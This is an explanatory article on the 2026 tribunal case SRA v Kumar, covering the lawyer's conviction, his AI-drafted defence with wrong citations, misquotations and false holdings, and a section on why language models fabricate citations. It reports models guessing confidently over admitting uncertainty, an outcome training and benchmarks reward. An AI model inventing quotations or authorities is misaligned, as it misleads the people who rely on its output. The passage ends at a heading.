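# SRA v Kumar, the lawyer struck off over AI-generated citations in his own disciplinary defence

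## The lawyer, the regulator and the first charge

*SRA v Kumar* is a disciplinary case from England and Wales about a lawyer who used generative AI to write his own defence. In an order dated 25 August 2026, the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal (SDT) struck Abhishek Kumar, a registered foreign lawyer, off the register that let him practise there. It found two charges proved. The first was that he had a criminal conviction for employing a man he knew could not lawfully work. The second was that he had answered the first charge with legal citations and quotations that an AI system had got wrong or invented. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal (2026) says on its case page that this was the first time a lawyer's use of AI in legal proceedings had been litigated before it. It adds that Kumar has appealed to the High Court and that the order remains in force in the meantime.

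The case made headlines because of AI, but it began as a more ordinary one about a lawyer with a conviction. The second charge is hard to understand without knowing about the proceedings already under way on the first.

### The register, the regulator and the tribunal

A registered foreign lawyer (RFL) belongs to a legal profession outside England and Wales and is not an English solicitor or barrister. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors, keeps the register. According to the SRA's guidance, *Registered Foreign lawyers*, a foreign lawyer must register to become a manager or part-owner of most English law firms. An RFL may advise on English law as well as the law of the home country, but may not practise alone or freelance. Statute reserves some work, such as the formal conduct of a lawsuit, for authorised lawyers, and an RFL can only assist with it under supervision.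 An RFL may do more in immigration, preparing documents for the tribunals and arguing cases at the first tier if the firm has the right authorisation. Kumar, who worked in immigration, joined the register on 6 December 2018.

RFLs have a narrower right to practise than solicitors, but their duties are no lighter. The SRA Principles, a short list of ethical standards, bind them at all times, and the SRA's Code of Conduct applies in full. In a 2006 judgment about an RFL named Butt, the High Court had already said that RFLs were "in broad terms" under the same rules and principles as solicitors, with some further limits. Kumar later argued that the leading judgment on lawyers' misuse of AI did not apply to him because he was not a solicitor.

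The SRA investigates misconduct and the tribunal judges it, though the SRA can deal with lesser cases itself. According to the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Joint statement from the SRA and SDT*, the SRA has been able to fine solicitors and traditional law firms up to £25,000 since July 2022, up from £2,000. Only the tribunal can suspend a solicitor or strike one off, and its fines have no upper limit. Its equivalent power over RFLs comes from Schedule 14 to the *Courts and Legal Services Act 1990*, which lets it make whatever order it thinks fit, including removal from the register. So when the SRA believes that a lawyer should no longer practise, it has to prosecute the lawyer before the tribunal and win.

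The SRA brings that prosecution before the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, which it does not control. Parliament set up the tribunal in the Solicitors Act 1974. According to the tribunal's *Constitution*, the Master of the Rolls, one of the most senior judges in England, appoints its members, who hear cases in panels of two solicitors of at least ten years' standing and one lay person. The Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, pays the running costs. Members of the public can also bring cases, but most come from the SRA.

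### From allegation to hearing

The SRA opens a case with a "rule 12 statement", named after rule 12 of *The Solicitors (Disciplinary Proceedings) Rules 2019*. The statement sets out the allegations and the facts behind them, with the SRA's documents attached. A solicitor member of the tribunal reads the papers and decides whether there is a case to answer. If the member doubts that there is, or finds the question difficult, a panel of three decides instead. Once the member or panel certifies a case to answer, a clerk sends both sides a timetable, which includes a date for the respondent's Answer, the formal written reply to the allegations. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's *Information Guide for Unrepresented Respondents* (2023) warns that the panel may draw adverse inferences from a missing Answer.

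Under rule 14, the SRA can send a supplementary statement adding new facts or new allegations to a case already under way, and these go through the same filter as the first set. It needs the tribunal's permission only if more than twelve months have passed since the original application, or if fewer than 30 days remain before the date fixed for the hearing. Kumar's rule 14 statement came just under five months after the rule 12 statement and 55 days before the hearing took place, so on those dates the SRA could add the AI charge without permission.

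The SRA must prove its allegation on the balance of probabilities, meaning the panel must think it more likely true than not. This civil standard has applied to every case certified since 25 November 2019. Before then, the tribunal used the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt. In the Kumar judgment the tribunal writes "beyond a balance of probabilities", which mixes the two standards, but the civil standard applied. The standard mattered little in this case because Kumar admitted most of the facts.

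Lawyers in such a case rely on authorities, which are earlier decisions that support a point of law, and identify them by neutral citation. In *Ayinde v Haringey LBC* [2025] EWHC 1383 (Admin), the judgment on AI misuse mentioned above, the parties' names are followed by the year, a code for the court (EWHC is the High Court of England and Wales), the judgment's number in that year's series, and the part of the court, here the Administrative Court. EWCA Civ stands for the civil division of the Court of Appeal. The citation is "neutral" because it is the same whichever publisher prints the judgment. The National Archives builds its web addresses from the same parts, so anyone who has the citation of the Butt judgment, [2006] EWHC 393 (Admin), can more or less work out its address. A citation with one wrong digit leads to some other case or to nothing, and one of Kumar's led to a dispute about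 intellectual property.

### The client, the visit and the plea

The facts of the first charge come from the judgment of the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal (2026), which identifies Kumar's client only as "the Client". Kumar had represented him in immigration matters since July 2016, through a firm called Kim's Law. The man had entered the UK in April 2013. His asylum claim was withdrawn in September 2019, which left him an overstayer from the date of his entry. Kumar acknowledged the withdrawal to the Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, and pointed to a further application for leave to remain (permission to stay). The application was refused on 1 November 2019.

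This correspondence made the later charge hard to resist. Under section 21 of the Immigration, Asylum and Nationality Act 2006, it is a crime to employ someone while knowing that their immigration status rules out the work. Employers accused of this can often dispute what they knew, but that was harder for Kumar because he had handled the file.

On 19 August 2020 Home Office investigators visited the office and spoke to the client, who said he worked there as an administrator and was paid cash in hand. The sentencing judge later found, based on mobile phone records, that the arrangement had lasted for months and that Kumar relied on the client to open the business and deal with money. The tribunal added that the client had been doing legal work.

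It remains unclear whose office the investigators visited. The tribunal says they arrived at "the Firm", its label for Rivington Solicitors Limited, which employed Kumar when the police arrested him. Legal Futures' *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* follows that account. Kumar maintained that the conduct was part of his work at Kim's Law and that his record at Rivington was clean. The tribunal does not resolve this, and at one point it refers to the administration of "the Respondent's business", a strange way to describe a firm where he was an employee. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (2026) lists both firms in its notice of the case, at different addresses, with Kim's Law under the separate regulator for immigration advisers. The charge did not depend on which office it was, because Kumar had employed the man and knew the man's status either way.

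The criminal case took more than three years. Kumar pleaded not guilty at his first plea hearing, in August 2022. As the trial approached, he asked for the charge to be put to him again and pleaded guilty. He was convicted on 29 January 2024. On 26 April 2024, Judge Edmunds KC sentenced him to a 12-month community order, which is served outside prison, with 150 hours of unpaid work.

The judge's remarks were severe for a sentence of that size. He assessed Kumar's culpability as high because Kumar knew both the immigration rules and this client's circumstances. He found that Kumar had deliberately broken provisions meant to combat overstaying and had "sought to undermine the immigration laws in this country". In the judge's view, paying cash in hand exploited the worker and took a job from people entitled to do it. He also noted that Kumar had lied to investigators when questioned and had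 continued to play down what he had done.

The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal gives three different names for the court that convicted Kumar. The charge names the Central Criminal Court, better known as the Old Bailey. The narrative names "the Central Crown Court at Isleworth", which is not the name of any court. The tribunal also quotes Kumar's own Answer, in which he accepts a conviction at Isleworth Crown Court. Isleworth is almost certainly right, because the Solicitors Regulation Authority (2026) also placed the conviction there when it announced the prosecution. The Old Bailey looks like a drafting slip in the charge. *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI evidence* (Ward-Brennan, 2026), a report for the newspaper City AM, repeats the slip.

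### Kumar's account and the tribunal's findings

At a preliminary hearing on 16 April 2026, Kumar confirmed that he would not challenge his conviction. In his Answer, however, he wrote that he had changed his plea while "under extreme medical and mental distress", unable to face a full trial, and that the plea was not an "admission of dishonest intent". He also denied hiding anything, saying that he had told his firm about the investigation and had believed in good faith that it would tell the SRA if the SRA needed to know. He argued that he had served his sentence and that excluding him from the profession as well would be "an unfair double punishment".

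Very little of this answered the charge. The SRA had not alleged dishonesty or concealment, and the offence does not require dishonesty; a person commits it by employing someone while having the relevant knowledge. The argument about the plea failed under rule 32(1) of the tribunal's rules. A certified copy of a conviction proves the offence, and the findings of fact behind the conviction are conclusive. Someone who pleaded guilty for reasons other than guilt may well resent that rule, but convictions are overturned through a criminal appeal, and Kumar himself said that he was not contesting his. The double-punishment argument has more substance, but it bears only on how the tribunal should respond to the misconduct.

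The SRA still had to show that the conviction amounted to a breach of its Principles, and it relied on three. Principle 1 requires a lawyer to uphold the rule of law and the proper administration of justice. Joshua Hitchens, the SRA's barrister, argued that a lawyer who deliberately breaks the immigration laws shows a serious disregard for the idea that the law applies equally to all. He stressed how closely the offence was related to Kumar's work. Principle 2 concerns public trust in the profession, and the SRA similarly argued that the public would not expect a lawyer, least of all an immigration lawyer, to commit this offence. Principle 5 requires integrity. Both the SRA and the tribunal took its meaning from *Wingate v SRA* [2018] EWCA Civ 366, in which the Court of Appeal described integrity as shorthand for "the higher standards which society expects from professional persons", which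 a lawyer can fail to meet without lying.

Kumar did not reply on any of the three. In a single short paragraph, the tribunal found the allegation proved in full. It held that he had failed to uphold the rule of law and the administration of justice, that this had put public trust at risk, and that he had acted without integrity under the *Wingate* test. The last finding needed more reasoning, since the tribunal says only that it applied the test and found a breach. Still, a better-argued defence seems unlikely to have succeeded on these facts, and the tribunal considered the conviction enough on its own to justify striking him off.

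### How a second charge joined the first

The disciplinary case moved much faster than the criminal one.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 November 2025 | The SRA decides to refer Kumar to the tribunal over his conviction |
| 8 January 2026 | The SRA makes its rule 12 statement |
| 12 March 2026 | Kumar files his Answer |
| 1 April 2026 | The SRA publishes its decision to prosecute |
| 8 April 2026 | The SRA's counsel finds faulty citations in the Answer, and the SRA writes to Kumar |
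| 9 April 2026 | Kumar admits by email that he used AI; the email contains further false material |
| 13 April 2026 | The SRA queries the email, and Kumar accepts that he used AI for that too |
| 16 April 2026 | Preliminary hearing |
| 4 June 2026 | The SRA adds the AI charge in a rule 14 statement |
| 25 June 2026 | Kumar answers the new charge |
| 29 July 2026 | The tribunal hears both charges in one day |
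| 25 August 2026 | Date of the written judgment and order |
| From 3 September 2026 | Press reports appear |

Kumar may have known the result well before the judgment came out. The tribunal usually announces its decision at once and releases its findings later, according to the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Prosecution before the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal*.

When the SRA published its notice on 1 April, the case was still only about the conviction, and Solicitor News' *Lawyer referred to tribunal after immigration offence conviction* reported it that way. The Answer with the false citations had already been on file for almost three weeks. A week after the notice, the SRA's counsel reviewed the Answer and found authorities with the wrong references, and others that did not support what Kumar had cited them for. The SRA wrote to him the same day. It pointed him to *Ayinde* and asked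 him to provide copies of the authorities, confirm whether he had used AI, and explain any authorities that did not exist. Kumar replied, and the SRA complained about his reply as well as the Answer.

So the AI charge arose during a prosecution that was already running. The SRA found the citations in a paper Kumar had served on it, not through a report from a judge who had come across them in a client's lawsuit. Kumar had addressed them to the same tribunal that would judge them. They were legal argument, not "evidence" as the City AM headline has it, and anyone with access to the judgments could compare what Kumar had written with what the courts had decided.

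This made the second charge unusually quick to prove. The SRA already held the Answer and the emails, which contained Kumar's admissions, and no witness gave oral evidence at the hearing. The SRA had no firm to investigate and no client to interview, because Kumar was acting for himself. The hearing took place twenty weeks after the false citations were filed and almost six years after the Home Office visit.

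## What Kumar cited and what the cases say

In the Answer he filed on 12 March 2026, Kumar cited earlier disciplinary cases to argue for a lenient outcome. *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Abhishek Kumar* (2026), the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's judgment in his own case, mentions four of them, all real decisions about solicitors. Kumar gave the wrong reference for two. He gave the right reference for the other two but attributed to each a point of law that the court had not decided. On 9 April he sent the SRA an email that was supposed to correct the errors. He corrected one reference, replaced another wrong reference with a different wrong one, and made new claims about three of the cases.

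| Case and correct citation | Kumar's Answer, 12 March | Kumar's email, 9 April | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SRA v Chan* [2015] EWHC 2659 (Admin) | Cited as [2020] EWHC 1502 (Admin) | Correct citation, for the claim that a tribunal must factor a practitioner's health into its assessment of their conduct | The tribunal had been too lenient with two solicitors and had to reconsider |
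| *SRA v James* [2018] EWHC 3058 (Admin) | Cited as [2018] EWCA Civ 1420, which belongs to an intellectual property case | Cited as [2018] EWCA Civ 2057, for the claim that "significant mental health issues" can soften the usual sanction | Three dishonest solicitors had to be struck off despite stress and ill health |
| *SRA v Day* [2018] EWHC 2726 (Admin) | Correct citation, for the claim that a tribunal must weigh a sanction's proportionality against personal circumstances and risk to the public | Apparently withdrawn | The SRA's appeal against the solicitors' acquittal failed; no sanction was at issue |
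| *Baxendale-Walker v Law Society* [2007] EWCA Civ 233 | Correct citation, for the claim that the SRA must act fairly | For the claim that the SRA must act as a "prosecutor" in the public interest | A regulator that properly brings a case should not ordinarily pay costs just because it loses |

The tribunal does not record what Kumar cited *Chan* and *James* for in the Answer. In summarising his mitigation, it says only that he used disputed authorities to argue that ill health and personal pressures should reduce his culpability and the sanction. It also does not name the AI system he used.

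### The exchange in April

The SRA wrote to Kumar on 8 April, referring him to *Ayinde*. It asked him to provide copies of his authorities and to explain any that did not exist. It was not yet claiming that any of the cases were invented.

Kumar replied on 9 April. He admitted that he had used AI to draft the Answer and to find case law. He said he had not meant to mislead anyone, pointed to stress and his mental health, and apologised. He seemed to abandon *Day* but defended the other three cases. He used AI again to write that defence, which gave the SRA a second faulty document to complain about.

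In the new material, Kumar gave [2018] EWCA Civ 2057 as the correct reference for *James*. Like his first attempt, this was a Court of Appeal citation, although the High Court had decided the case. He also attributed quotations to *James* that the SRA could not find in the judgment. His reference for *Chan* was now correct, but the SRA could not see how the case supported his point about health. He put the word "prosecutor" in quotation marks when describing *Baxendale-Walker*, so the SRA took it for a quotation from the Court of Appeal's judgment, which does not contain the word.

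On 13 April the SRA put these points to him. It asked which passages of *Chan* he relied on, again requested copies of the authorities, and asked whether AI had written this email too. Kumar replied the same day that AI had written it. He accepted that the email contained errors, apologised, and said he lacked the expertise to verify the AI's output.

That explanation is hard to accept for much of what went wrong. Anyone can check whether the word "prosecutor" occurs in a judgment by searching the text. Working out what an appeal about costs decided does take some legal training, but Kumar was a registered lawyer. He also told the tribunal that he had enrolled on the Legal Practice Course to qualify as a solicitor in England and Wales.

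Kumar never supplied the copies. He told the SRA that he could not provide "professional PDF copies", although its email of 13 April had not asked for any particular format. Hitchens, the SRA's barrister, told the tribunal of the obvious worry that even by then Kumar might not have read the cases. The tribunal made no express finding on this, but Kumar's email of 13 April supports the suspicion. In it he cut his list to two authorities, *James* for "mental health mitigation" and *Baxendale-Walker* for "procedural fairness". *Baxendale-Walker* is about who pays the costs of a disciplinary case, which anyone who had just read it would have known.

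Kumar later described this exchange more favourably than the emails allow. In his June reply to the AI charge, he cited as evidence of transparency that on 13 April he had openly admitted using AI and withdrawn the erroneous authorities. He had admitted using AI, but he had kept *Baxendale-Walker*. He also argued that he had done no lasting harm, because the tribunal had let him file an amended and verified Answer. Hitchens said that, apart from the admissions in the email of 9 April, which had errors of its own, Kumar never amended the Answer, and the tribunal treats that as fact.

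### *James* and the argument from ill health

*Solicitors Regulation Authority v James* (2018) comes closest to what Kumar wanted to argue, but the High Court ruled against all three lawyers in it. Two judges decided the three appeals together. Sovani James, a clinical negligence solicitor, had misled a client and her own firm for 17 months about the progress of a claim, and had backdated four letters to support this. Esteddar MacGregor, a compliance officer, learned that a partner at her firm was fabricating interpreters' invoices to deceive the Legal Aid Agency. She helped to check the false invoices against calendars and reported nothing for at least eight months. Peter Naylor had sent a client five emails implying that he had made applications to the financial regulator, when he had not.

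The disciplinary tribunal found all three solicitors dishonest. Dishonesty almost always leads to striking off unless there are "exceptional circumstances", which the tribunal found in each case, partly because of the solicitors' mental health. It gave each of them a two-year suspension but did not put it into immediate effect, so they could keep working under restrictions. The SRA appealed, and the High Court struck off all three.

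Lord Justice Flaux explained that a tribunal deciding whether circumstances are exceptional must look above all at how serious the dishonesty was, how long it lasted, whether the solicitor repeated it and whom it harmed. The tribunal should also weigh mental health, but this is not a "trump card". Stress and depression are common among professionals and cannot "without more" make a case exceptional. Nor can pressure of work, even in a firm as unpleasant as the one that employed James.

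Kumar relied on *James* to ask for leniency, but the court in that case had taken leniency away from three people, so its lesson was close to the opposite of the one he drew. The case the AI supplied was still relevant, as Hitchens accepted that it was largely about mental health and sanction.

The quotations in the email of 9 April show the same mixture. Kumar wrote that "significant mental health issues" could be a "small category of cases" in which the usual sanctions might be mitigated. Flaux does refer to a "small residual category of cases", so the second phrase is only one word short of the original. But Kumar made illness itself the category, whereas Flaux's consists of dishonesty cases in which striking off would be disproportionate. Whether a case belongs there depends mainly on the nature of the dishonesty. Flaux mentions only two reported examples, both isolated lapses. One solicitor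 had written the names of two absent colleagues on a couple's wills as witnesses, and another had given false details of the driver on a speeding form.

*James* contained a better argument for Kumar. Its strict rule applies to dishonesty, which the SRA never alleged against him. Flaux contrasts dishonesty with "some lesser professional misconduct" and accepts that a harsh workplace might excuse carelessness or a lapse of concentration. Kumar could have argued that the rule did not apply to him and that his health therefore deserved more weight than the three solicitors' health had received. I doubt he would have won with this argument.

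The same judgment quotes Lord Justice Moses's earlier warning that striking off "is not reserved for offences of dishonesty". The solicitors in *James* also had psychiatrists' reports, whereas Kumar relied on fit notes, which the tribunal found insufficient.

When the tribunal applied *James* to Kumar, it cited the case as [2018] EWHC 2058 (Admin), but the correct number is 3058.

### Three cases cited for things they did not decide

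*Chan* is an odd choice for a lawyer seeking leniency. Richard Chan and Rajob Ali were partners in a Harrogate firm. According to the digest *Solicitors Regulation Authority v Ali Chan and Others*, they were accused of introducing clients to schemes for saving stamp duty, the tax on property purchases, without properly explaining the risks or the commissions. The tribunal fined them £15,000. Kingsley Napley's *Case update* (2015) reports that the SRA appealed, arguing that this outcome did not fit the tribunal's own findings of fact, and that the High Court largely agreed. According to Norris (2015), in *SDLT schemes and the risk of professional misconduct*, the court held that the facts could only mean that the solicitors had lacked integrity and had failed to act independently.

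The court sent the case back to the tribunal, which replaced the fines with three-year suspensions. The SRA had wanted both men struck off, according to Legal Futures' *Tribunal upgrades fines for solicitors who ran SDLT avoidance schemes*. The SRA had not alleged dishonesty in *Chan* either. If anything, the case helped the SRA against Kumar, because it showed that a solicitor can be found to lack integrity without an allegation of dishonesty and that a tribunal can err by being too lenient.

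In *Day*, the SRA prosecuted the law firm Leigh Day and three of its solicitors over how they had handled claims for Iraqis who alleged unlawful killing and torture by British forces. After a six-week hearing in 2017, the tribunal dismissed every allegation. According to Fountain Court Chambers, whose barristers appeared in the case, there were 20 allegations, and the SRA appealed on nine. The High Court dismissed the appeal. The case was the SRA's longest and most expensive prosecution up to then, according to Legal Futures' *SRA loses appeal over failed Leigh Day mega-prosecution*.

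Kumar cited *Day* for the claim that a tribunal must consider whether a sanction is proportionate in light of the lawyer's personal circumstances. The court in *Day* had no sanction to review because nobody had received one. The SRA quoted paragraph 60 of the judgment, which says both sides had agreed to leave any question of sanction until the court had ruled on the appeal.

Crimeline's *Solicitors Regulation Authority v Day & Ors* describes a £25,000 payment that broke a rule on referral fees for a few months, until a later agreement regularised it. The tribunal decided that this breach was not serious enough to be professional misconduct, and the High Court let that stand. The real decision might also have given a respondent a starting point for arguing that careless citations fell short of misconduct.

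*Baxendale-Walker* concerned a solicitor, Paul Baxendale-Walker, who gave a bank a false reference in 1994. He assured it that a Mr Nurkiman was a person of integrity and good standing, although he had never met the man and knew nothing about him. The tribunal suspended him for three years. It dismissed a separate allegation about evidence he had given in court and, because he had partly succeeded, ordered the Law Society, then the regulator, to pay 30% of his costs. The Divisional Court reversed the costs order and told him to pay 60% of the Law Society's costs.

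Baxendale-Walker appealed again and lost. In *Baxendale-Walker v The Law Society* (2007), the Court of Appeal explained why the usual rule that the loser pays does not apply to disciplinary cases. The Law Society brings these cases in the public interest, and the risk of paying costs whenever a properly brought case failed might discourage it from doing its job. A regulator may still have to pay if it brings a case improperly or makes a shambles of it.

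The word "fairness" occurs in two places in the judgment, first in a summary of the solicitor's argument that the profession as a whole should bear the costs of a failed prosecution, and again in paragraph 42, which describes the 60% order as a fair result. (The tribunal in Kumar's case cites this as paragraph 2, presumably a typo.) Neither passage establishes a duty of fair procedure. Kumar's later claim, about a "prosecutor" in the public interest, is slightly closer to the judgment, since the court says that the Law Society acts in the public interest. But the court says this to protect the regulator from costs, not to give the accused solicitor a right against it.

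These errors were pointless because Kumar barely needed the cases. The SRA readily accepted that it had to act fairly, and the tribunal states in its judgment that a sanction must be fair and proportionate, so he could have made both points without citing anything.

*Baxendale-Walker* might have helped Kumar if he had read it. At the hearing he asked to be suspended instead of struck off, and Baxendale-Walker was a solicitor who had made a false statement to a bank and was not struck off. The Law Society had not alleged dishonesty on that point. The tribunal had called Baxendale-Walker "extraordinarily reckless", and Kumar described his own errors as the product of recklessness. Kumar could have used this real case to argue for a suspension, although Baxendale-Walker had no criminal conviction to answer for and the Court of Appeal gave little weight to comparisons between sanctions unless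 they revealed a serious disparity.

### Five kinds of fault

In the AI charge, the SRA listed five things that could be wrong with Kumar's authorities. It joined them with "and/or" and did not say which authority had which fault. Comparing his filings with the judgments gives roughly this result:

| Fault in the SRA's list | Answer, 12 March | Email, 9 April |
|---|---|---|
| The authority did not exist | None | None |
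| The citation was incorrect | *Chan*, *James* | *James* |
| Kumar misquoted the principle in the authority | *Day*, *Baxendale-Walker* | *James*, *Baxendale-Walker* |
| The authority did not contain the passage quoted | No example given | *James*, *Baxendale-Walker* |
| The authority did not support the proposition | *Day*, *Baxendale-Walker* | *Chan*, *Baxendale-Walker* |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Misquoting a principle is nearly the same fault as citing a case for something it does not support, and *Day* fits either description. *James* is the clearest example of a misquoted principle, because the principle exists and Kumar distorted it. The complaint about "prosecutor" is the weakest, because it concerns a single word, and people put single words in quotation marks for reasons other than quoting. But Kumar did not make that argument, and he accepted that the email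 relied on inaccurate quotes.

The fourth row shows a small mismatch between the charge and the tribunal's examples. The SRA accused Kumar of putting "misleading quotations" in both the Answer and the email. But all the tribunal's examples of words he wrongly attributed to a court come from the email, which he wrote after the SRA had warned him.

### Whether the cases were fake

The four cases that the tribunal discusses from Kumar's Answer all exist, although AI systems do invent whole cases. The tribunal notes that there is a *Chan* and a *James* and that *Day* exists, and it discusses what the court decided in *Baxendale-Walker*. Much of the press coverage nonetheless described Kumar's authorities as fake cases. Legal Futures used the phrase "fake AI-generated cases" in its headline, Legal Cheek titled its article *Lawyer used fake AI cases to defend himself at disciplinary tribunal*,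 and Ward-Brennan wrote that the Answer included "non-existent cases". The Law Gazette was more accurate in calling them "false citations".

The journalists had some excuse, because the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal contradicts itself. In the executive summary of its judgment, it says it found the charge about the email proved "in respect of the citing of non-existent cases and incorrect legal propositions". Later, when assessing harm, it distinguishes between citing cases or propositions that do not exist and "providing incorrect citations, as occurred here". The natural reading of that sentence is that Kumar had not cited non-existent cases.

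The two passages probably differ because the summary was loosely drafted, perhaps carrying over wording from the SRA's list, where non-existence comes first. They could be reconciled if a real name with a false reference counted as a non-existent case, since there is no *SRA v Chan* from 2020. But the summary applies the phrase to the email, and by then Kumar had the right reference for *Chan*, which leaves only *James*, with its second wrong number. The next sentence of the summary says that typographical errors in citations were not serious enough to be misconduct. The tribunal would therefore have to treat the number given for *James* as something worse than a typographical error, and it never explains why.

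The phrase "incorrect citations" in the later passage is not quite right either. It covers the wrong numbers for *Chan* and *James*, but not the more serious problem with *Day* and *Baxendale-Walker*, which Kumar cited by their correct numbers for propositions that those courts never laid down. In the same sentence, the tribunal suggests that inventing a case or a proposition may involve a different degree of harm and culpability from getting a reference wrong. The tribunal identifies no case that Kumar invented, but its findings on *Day* and *Baxendale-Walker* go beyond wrong references.

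## How a language model produces false citations, and how a check finds them

The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal says only that Kumar's software involved "large language models". It gives no name, version or prompt, so nobody can reconstruct his session from the judgment. But large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, all write text in much the same way. They get some parts of a legal citation right far more easily than others, and Kumar's errors are mostly in the parts they find harder to get right.

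### How a model writes a citation

A language model works with tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word may be a single token, while a rare word or a long number usually takes several. The model uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A page of legal argument takes many hundreds of these rounds. The software doesn't look up the cases it cites unless its makers have connected it to a search tool.

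The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model until it predicts a huge collection of text well. Regular patterns are easy to learn this way, and neutral citations all have the same form, so a model trained on many of them will rarely produce one that looks wrong. The number in a citation is harder to learn, because neither the parties' names nor the subject of the dispute helps to predict it. Unless the training text linked that number to that case often enough, the model will produce another number that looks just as plausible.

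Kumar's two attempts at *James* show the difference.

| Part of the citation | What helps to predict it | Answer, 12 March | Email, 9 April | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | The topic: solicitors, discipline, ill health | James, MacGregor and Naylor | The same | The same |
| Year | Other text about the case | 2018 | 2018 | 2018 |
| Court | Only a few courts hear such appeals | EWCA Civ | EWCA Civ | EWHC (Admin) |
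| Number | Nothing, short of having learned it | 1420 | 2057 | 3058 |

The citation named the wrong court, but a plausible one, since the Court of Appeal also decides cases about solicitors, such as *Wingate v SRA* in 2018. *James* was number 3058 in the High Court's series for the year, so there were thousands of possible wrong numbers, and a wrong number of ordinary size will usually belong to some other judgment. This is how a case about three dishonest solicitors can end up with the reference of an intellectual property dispute. Human slips tend to look different. When the tribunal misprinted the number as 2058, it got one digit wrong, whereas all four digits of 1420 are wrong.

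A language model produces false quotations in the same way. It generates the words after an opening quotation mark by the same calculation as the words before it, so they will sound like a judgment whether or not a judge wrote them. Sometimes they come close to what a judge did write, as with the phrase "small category of cases" in Kumar's email.

False holdings probably come more from the request. In legal writing, a sentence that cites a case nearly always states a rule that the case supports. If someone asks for authority that ill health should reduce a sanction, the most likely continuation is a case name followed by the rule the person wanted. Training may have linked *Day* firmly to solicitors' discipline, and even to its correct citation, without enabling the model to reproduce what the court decided. The model can then cite a real case correctly but give it a false holding.

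### Why training rewards a guess

When a language model lacks the number it is asked for, it can output "I don't know", but often does not. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. Kumar's two numbers for *James* fit the same pattern, though he may have used different systems in March and April.

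Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to both main stages of training. Their argument about the first stage is mathematical. Suppose someone mixes true statements and false ones in equal shares and uses the model's own probabilities to sort them. The share that ends up in the wrong pile sets a minimum for the share of errors in the text the model writes:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

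V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible but false ones. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the training text, and it is normally small after the first stage. For a fact that follows no pattern, sorting is little better than guessing, so the sorting error approaches one half. If there are also thousands of false versions for each true one, V/E is close to zero and the minimum error rate approaches 100%. Spelling follows patterns, so its sorting error and minimum error rate are both low.

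They derive a second minimum error rate, for arbitrary facts of this kind. The model can be expected to get wrong at least the share of them that appears exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model can be expected to invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives.

A citation number is as arbitrary as a birthday, so the argument applies fairly well to obscure judgments. It applies less well to *James*, because later decisions cite it, including the one that struck Kumar off. The theorem also covers models that have completed only the first stage of training, before developers train them further to be helpful and accurate, so it does not show that the errors in Kumar's Answer were inevitable.

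Further training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it should, but the tests developers use to judge their models discourage this. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could raise a model's score but not lower it. The later version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on a set of factual questions. The older o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

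The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and declining to answer scores zero, a model with probability p of being right averages p − 3(1 − p) points by answering. Answering therefore scores better than declining only when p exceeds 75%.

They also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time, using 4,326 questions. Each model answered every question twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. Every model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, which gives a developer competing on accuracy a reason to leave the safeguard out. A system that produced 1420 on one run and 2057 on the next would have failed this check and given no number for *James*.

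Human raters may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people who grade answers during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible invention can score higher than an admission of not knowing. But Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, point out that training on human feedback has also reduced some kinds of false answer. OpenAI's plain-language summary of their work, *Why language models hallucinate*, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

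### Asking for a correction

When Kumar used AI again after the SRA's letter of 8 April, the resulting email had the right number for *Chan* and a new wrong one for *James*. Mixed results like this are to be expected, because a request for the correct citation starts the same process again with the complaint added to the text. In ordinary writing, an apology and a replacement usually follow a complaint, so the model is likely to produce both, whether or not it has learned the right number.

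Language models are also better at spotting a bad citation than at supplying a good one. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models from 2025 and earlier, without search tools, on nearly 24,000 questions built from 1,000 American judicial opinions. One task described a legal problem from an opinion and asked for the authorities the court had cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. When the models were given a citation or a case to judge, and to correct if necessary, scores ranged from about 40 to 96.

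The first task gave no credit for a real and relevant case unless the court in question had cited it, so a score of 6.8 does not mean that 93% of the answers were invented. But for 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of the bad answers on the tasks that required recalling cases named a specific authority instead of expressing uncertainty.

Chen and colleagues also tried telling three open models not to guess. The share of bad answers that named a specific authority fell from 100% to 62.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 89.8% to 69.9% for Qwen3-14B, but barely changed for Mistral-7B. The rate of correct citations stayed close to zero for all three. Adding "do not invent cases" to a prompt may therefore reduce false citations, but it is unlikely to make the model give more correct ones.

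### How often models get citations wrong

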